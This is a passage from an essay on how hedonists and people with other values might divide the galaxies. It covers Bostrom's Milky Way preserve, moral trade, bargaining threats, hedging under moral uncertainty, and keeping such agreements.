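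In a passage Häggström quotes from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests letting a pleasure-maximising machine convert everything "except a small preserve, say the Milky Way". By his figures, a hundred billion galaxies would still go to pleasure. In the preserve, humans and animals could build civilisations that lasted for billions of years, and perhaps develop into "beatific posthuman spirits".

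Pearce would leave civilisation, wherever it is, as a "negligible island" of minds living on gradients of bliss, and convert the matter outside it into utilitronium. He calls this compromise inelegant in theory but effective in practice. He expects that most people who refuse to become utilitronium themselves wouldn't care about the conversion of matter they never encounter, such as a rock on the far side of the Moon.

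A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area*, proposes converting only unthinking matter into hedonium, and only outside solar systems that contain life. The writer believes hedonium is the best possible outcome, and hopes people will accept it once they no longer fear it would kill them. Art and culture would continue in the inhabited systems, in case something besides pleasure matters.

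The forum proposal leaves far less for everyone else than Bostrom's does. If the reachable universe has 10²² stars in 20 billion galaxies, an average galaxy has 500 billion stars, so one inhabited system is a tiny fraction of the Milky Way. Under it, humanity could never settle a second star, and hedonists would gain almost nothing from the restriction. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider a much more generous split, in which humans would get 0.01% of resources, equivalent to two million of the 20 billion galaxies, and the rest would go to digital minds that are extremely efficient at turning resources into well-being.

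### Nearly everything for both sides

A hedonist with a linear view who gives up one galaxy in 20 billion still gets 99.999999995% of what she wants. Someone with a bounded view can do just as well. If a perfect utopia around one star scores 0.5 out of 1, as in the earlier illustration, a galaxy with 500 billion such utopias falls short of the maximum by two parts in a trillion. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that their own split would be about 99.99% as good as the best option for a total utilitarian, and at least 90% as good for ordinary humans.

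Häggström thinks the fractions are misleading. He imagines Bostrom writing the last bit of the program that decides whether to spare the Milky Way. The other galaxies become hedonium either way, so his choice affects only this one. He might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, that choice would be far worse than anything people have ever done. Häggström compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He admits, however, that he would also prefer to spare the Milky Way.

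His objection is hard to answer if a hedonist could have every galaxy just by asking, but other people may be able to stop her. If she has a 50% chance of success when she demands everything, offering to spare one galaxy is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than one part in 40 billion, which almost any reduction in opposition would do.

### Trading across moral differences

Such a deal would be a moral trade, which Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) defines as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria, a vegetarian who worries about animals, agrees to give 1% of her income to the global poor. In return, Paul, who already gives them a tenth of his income, agrees to give up meat. Both think the world is better as a result.

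People with directly opposed aims can trade too. If one person is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and another is about to give the same amount to a campaign against it, they can agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. Two civilisations arming against each other could make a similar deal and spend the savings on their own galaxies.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) applies this idea to the long-term future. It argues that most people are unlikely ever to agree about what is good, or to act on it if they did. Its more hopeful scenario needs only a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, who reach the right moral view and want to use most of their resources to promote it. They could then buy what others value less. Similarly, a multi-millionaire with a passion for Roman coins might acquire most of those showing Julius Caesar, although he owns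 very little of the world's wealth.

Suppose hedonists own 0.1% of the galaxies, or 20 million, and everyone else is content with the Milky Way. The hedonists could offer their stake in the Milky Way, or help with things that people want soon, in exchange for all the distant galaxies. Their holdings would grow nearly a thousandfold. The others might demand a lot in return, because they would know how much the hedonists wanted the galaxies, but both sides should be able to gain.

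Differences over place, time and risk create more opportunities for trade. *Stratified Utopia* distinguishes resources near Earth, available within the next million years or so, from distant galaxies and the far future. Someone who loves the actual Earth won't accept a copy of it elsewhere, while a hedonist has no reason to care where pleasure occurs. The hedonist might also trade one galaxy that is certainly empty for three that each have a 50% chance of already belonging to aliens, since she would get one and a half on average.

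Forethought expects superintelligent advisers to find many such deals and to make contracts that nobody can break. These arguments have made MacAskill more optimistic. In his 2022 book, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. His estimate is now between 5% and 10%.

### When both sides want everything

Bostrom's preserve gives very little to someone whose other values are linear. If every extra galaxy of art and friendship is as good as the last, a single galaxy gives her one part in 20 billion of what she wants. A reader of the forum post objected on similar grounds, wanting to turn a lot of matter into art, culture and diverse conscious beings. The reader refused to hand over 99.9999% of the universe, but accepted that hedonists could do as they liked with their own part. If two linear groups divide the galaxies equally, each gets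 half of what it wants, and either can get more only at the other's expense.

The two groups could look for a single use of the galaxies that suits both, such as a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. If the groups are equal, this is better than a division only if it achieves more than half of the best possible result on each view. On the illustrative scores given earlier, a universe of gradients of bliss would give a hedonist only 8.5% of her best possible result, while filling her half of the galaxies with hedonium would give her 50%. She would reject gradients of bliss even if the other group thought them perfect.

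Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* points out that even an almost perfect compromise has limited benefits. If two equal groups found a use of every galaxy that gave each group 99.999% of what it wanted, each would get only about twice what it would have had without trade. A hundredfold gain would require a use that was nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems at once.

People with similar values can be the worst trading partners when they want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two believers who worship different gods may gain less from a deal with each other than either would from a deal with an environmentalist. Two hedonists who disagree about which experience is the most pleasant have the same problem. Each thinks the other is wasting galaxies, and neither can offer anything else the other wants.

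If the correct view is linear, its supporters will therefore get roughly what they start with. *Convergence and Compromise* guesses that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with linear values as among people in general. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, altruists would make up about 1% of those competing for the distant galaxies, and only some of them would have the correct view. Their rivals might want to use the galaxies to make copies of themselves or build shrines.

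People who still lack ordinary goods might give up their claims to distant galaxies for little in return, but once they are rich enough to have everything else, they may want the galaxies too. A hedonist therefore has a reason to make the deal early, before she knows much about what pleasure is or how to produce it.

Much larger gains are possible if many people share a goal, even if none of them cares about it strongly. Suppose a million people own one galaxy each. Each would get a thousand times as much value from filling a galaxy with simulations of himself as from filling it with something that everyone values a little. If they acted separately, they would all simulate themselves. If they all produced the shared good instead, there would be a million galaxies of something each person values a thousandth as much, so each would be a thousand times better off.

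Everyone would prefer to let others pay for the shared good, so Forethought thinks funding it may require a government that can tax people. Many people must also have a share of power, since the gains grow with the number who contribute. The shared good could be hedonium, but civilisations of happy and flourishing people seem much more likely, given how few respondents in Inglis's survey wanted universal bliss.

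### Threats

Bargaining gives people a reason to make threats as well as offers, and Forethought considers such threats a serious danger. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't care about them at all. She can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably wish she had never existed. Ord describes a milder case, in which someone starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

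A classical utilitarian is especially vulnerable to threats, because there is no limit to how much pain would matter to her. Suppose 1% of all resources goes to carrying out threats by making dolorium, and the other 99% goes to making hedonium. If pain and pleasure take the same energy to produce, the net total is 98 instead of 100. If a unit of energy can produce a hundred times as much pain as pleasure, the total is −1. Views that count good and bad separately, and limit only the good, are even more vulnerable.

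Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. A legal system that prevented threats would help, but *Convergence and Compromise* doubts that every group would accept one, or that it would necessarily last. Little public research exists on the problem, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

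If civilisation can prevent such threats, Forethought expects trade to bring about a mostly great future on every kind of view it considers except linear ones, such as classical utilitarianism.

### One person who can't decide

The forum post describes its preserve as a hedge in case hedonism is wrong. One uncertain person can hedge alone, whereas bargaining involves several people, each of whom may be certain. Ord notes that a bargain has a default, which is what happens if the parties don't agree, and that moral uncertainty has no equivalent. A hedonist can reject an offer that leaves her worse off than the default, but nobody does this on behalf of a theory that someone only half believes. The share given to hedonism therefore depends on hedonists' power if it is set by bargaining, but on the probability that hedonism is true and the stakes involved if it is set by hedging.

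Suppose one person controls every galaxy, and gives hedonism a 30% chance of being true and a theory of flourishing a 70% chance. Suppose also that achieving the best future matters equally on both theories. The table shows the fraction of the best possible result she can expect.

| Galaxies used for hedonium | If the value of flourishing is linear | If one galaxy is enough for flourishing |
|---|---|---|
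| None | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| All but one | 0.30 | almost 1.00 |
| All | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Bostrom's preserve is an excellent hedge if one galaxy is enough for flourishing. But if value rises linearly with the number of galaxies under both theories, she should use every galaxy for the theory she thinks likelier. Dividing them 30–70 to match her confidence would give an expected value of only 0.58, compared with 0.70 from using them all for flourishing.

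The preserve looks less attractive if more is at stake under hedonism. If one galaxy of hedonium would matter more than 2⅓ times as much, assuming hedonism is true, as everything the preserve could achieve, assuming flourishing is what counts, she should convert the preserve too. Häggström's comparison between 10⁴⁵ beings and 10²⁴ suggests that a hedonist would put the ratio far higher. Shulman and Bostrom accept that moral uncertainty might justify spending everything on the most efficient minds, but find it more plausible that it would justify reserving something for existing humans.

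Someone whose theories are all linear can have other reasons to divide the galaxies. She might be averse to risk, and prefer a future that is certain to be partly right to one that might be entirely wrong. For example, if she is 30% confident in hedonism and maximises the expected square root of the share that goes to the right goal, she will give hedonism about 16% of the galaxies. She might also think it unfair for any group to take everything, however good its arguments.

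Another reason to divide the cosmos is to avoid war. If two equally strong groups would destroy a fifth of all resources by fighting, each can expect 40% from war and 50% from an equal division. But they could also avoid war by tossing a coin, as Ord suggests for people who can't agree on a project. If both groups' values are linear in resources, an even chance of getting everything is worth exactly as much to them as half. The loser would have to keep its word, though, while a division gives each group a share that it would risk by breaking the agreement.

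### Neighbours who object

Pearce may be right that most people wouldn't mind a blissful rock on the Moon, but they might feel differently about 20 billion galaxies of hedonium. Suppose a woman values having her own galaxy at 1, and each galaxy of hedonium elsewhere subtracts one ten-billionth. The hedonium would subtract 2 in total, so she would prefer an empty universe to this compromise. She wouldn't object if she thought hedonium was merely worthless. It isn't clear how many people share her view, because the respondents who rejected universal bliss in Inglis's survey were rejecting it for every sentient being, not for matter that would otherwise be lifeless.

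People who care mainly about suffering gain nothing from hedonium, and they have reason to fear anyone who makes minds on such a scale. If one part in a billion of the hedonium suffered, the suffering would fill 20 galaxies. A hedonist who thought pain and pleasure equally intense would lose only about two billionths of the total value, so she would have little reason to devote many resources to preventing it.

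A deal is still possible, because someone who wants only to reduce suffering has no other use for most of the galaxies. He might let the hedonists have them if they agreed to spend 5% of their resources on inspections. Shulman and Bostrom think that restrictions on efficient ways of producing misery would be an important part of any compromise, even if they made humans somewhat worse off. But no inspections would satisfy a person who thinks that pleasure can never justify even a small risk of torture.

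### Keeping the agreement

Hedonists might not honor the division once they had their galaxies. As Ord points out, most forms of consequentialism tell people to break a deal if nobody can enforce it and their reputation won't suffer. A classical utilitarian who had converted every galaxy except the one preserved for others might have nobody left to trade with. She would then see the preserve as a galaxy that could be producing more pleasure.

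Shulman and Bostrom consider this harder than describing a future that suits both sides. As one solution, they suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the agreement and will design their successors to uphold it too. They compare the privileges humans would keep to the protection people now give other minorities with expensive needs, including white rhinos and the British royal family. They also ask whether it is wrong to design minds to consent.

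A division that lasted this way would itself be a lock-in. It would preserve several goals instead of one, but only those with supporters at the time of the agreement. A division made in Bentham's day would have left almost nothing for the welfare of animals. A deal between a handful of powerful people would be riskier, because the correct view is less likely to have a supporter among them. A majority vote could also go wrong if the majority banned things that only a minority valued.

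The parties could reduce this danger by assigning only a few galaxies at first. Galaxies move out of reach so slowly that waiting even 10,000 years would lose very little. Another reader of the forum post similarly thought that hedonists should support a long reflection, because converting 99.999% of the universe seems like a bad idea without extraordinary confidence in one's ethics. But a hedonist who waits gives up the chance of an early deal on good terms. After 10,000 years, the people who once wanted only the Milky Way might want the other galaxies too.
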